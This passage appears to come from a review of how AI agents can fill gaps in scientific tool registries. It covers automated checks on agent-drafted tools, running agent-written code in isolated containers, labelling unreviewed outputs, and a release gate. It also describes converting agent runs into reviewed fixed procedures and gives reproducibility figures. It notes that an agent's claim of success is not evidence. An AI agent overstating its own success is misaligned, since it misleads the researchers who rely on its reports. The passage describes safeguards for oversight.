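A larger registry leaves fewer gaps. *Bohrium + SciMaster* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a platform led by the Beijing company DP Technology. The platform packages tools, datasets and laboratory equipment with defined inputs and outputs, and logs every run. Strickland and colleagues suggest separate levels of trust, so that a registry can include tools from the wider community without making them look as reliable as reviewed ones.

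A model can also draft the missing tool. Strickland and colleagues propose requiring the draft to pass automated checks of its parameters, its documentation and whether the service it needs is available. These checks don't show whether the method suits the data. The Galaxy workflow that left out the conversion of chromosome labels also had its steps in a sensible order, so passing a check on form is weak evidence that a tool works.

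The quickest option is to let the agent write code for the missing step and run it in an isolated container. Strickland and colleagues leave open whether a system can allow this and still keep its guarantees. The system could limit the damage by labelling the step's output, and every result that depends on it, as unreviewed. The geneticist could then explore with her quality filter, and a release gate could keep the labelled results out of her paper until somebody had checked the code.

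If the filter proves useful, it can become a registered step. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (2026) recommends recording what the agent tried, including failed attempts, and using that record to draft a procedure that states its preconditions and expected outputs. The procedure can be shared only after evaluation and expert review, and staff must be able to withdraw it. The agent's claim that it succeeded doesn't count as evidence, and a laboratory that adopts the procedure must check that it suits its own equipment.

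*Progressive Crystallization* (2026) reports that this conversion raised reproducibility from roughly 50% for agent runs to about 90% for runs with schema checks and 100% for fixed procedures. The paper argues that a fixed procedure is at least as safe as the agent run it came from on the four properties the paper tracks, which are auditability, reproducibility, compliance and control over possible damage. All four can improve while the procedure repeats a mistake that the agent made, so before the geneticist registers her quality filter, she should check whether it removes more people from one population than from another.
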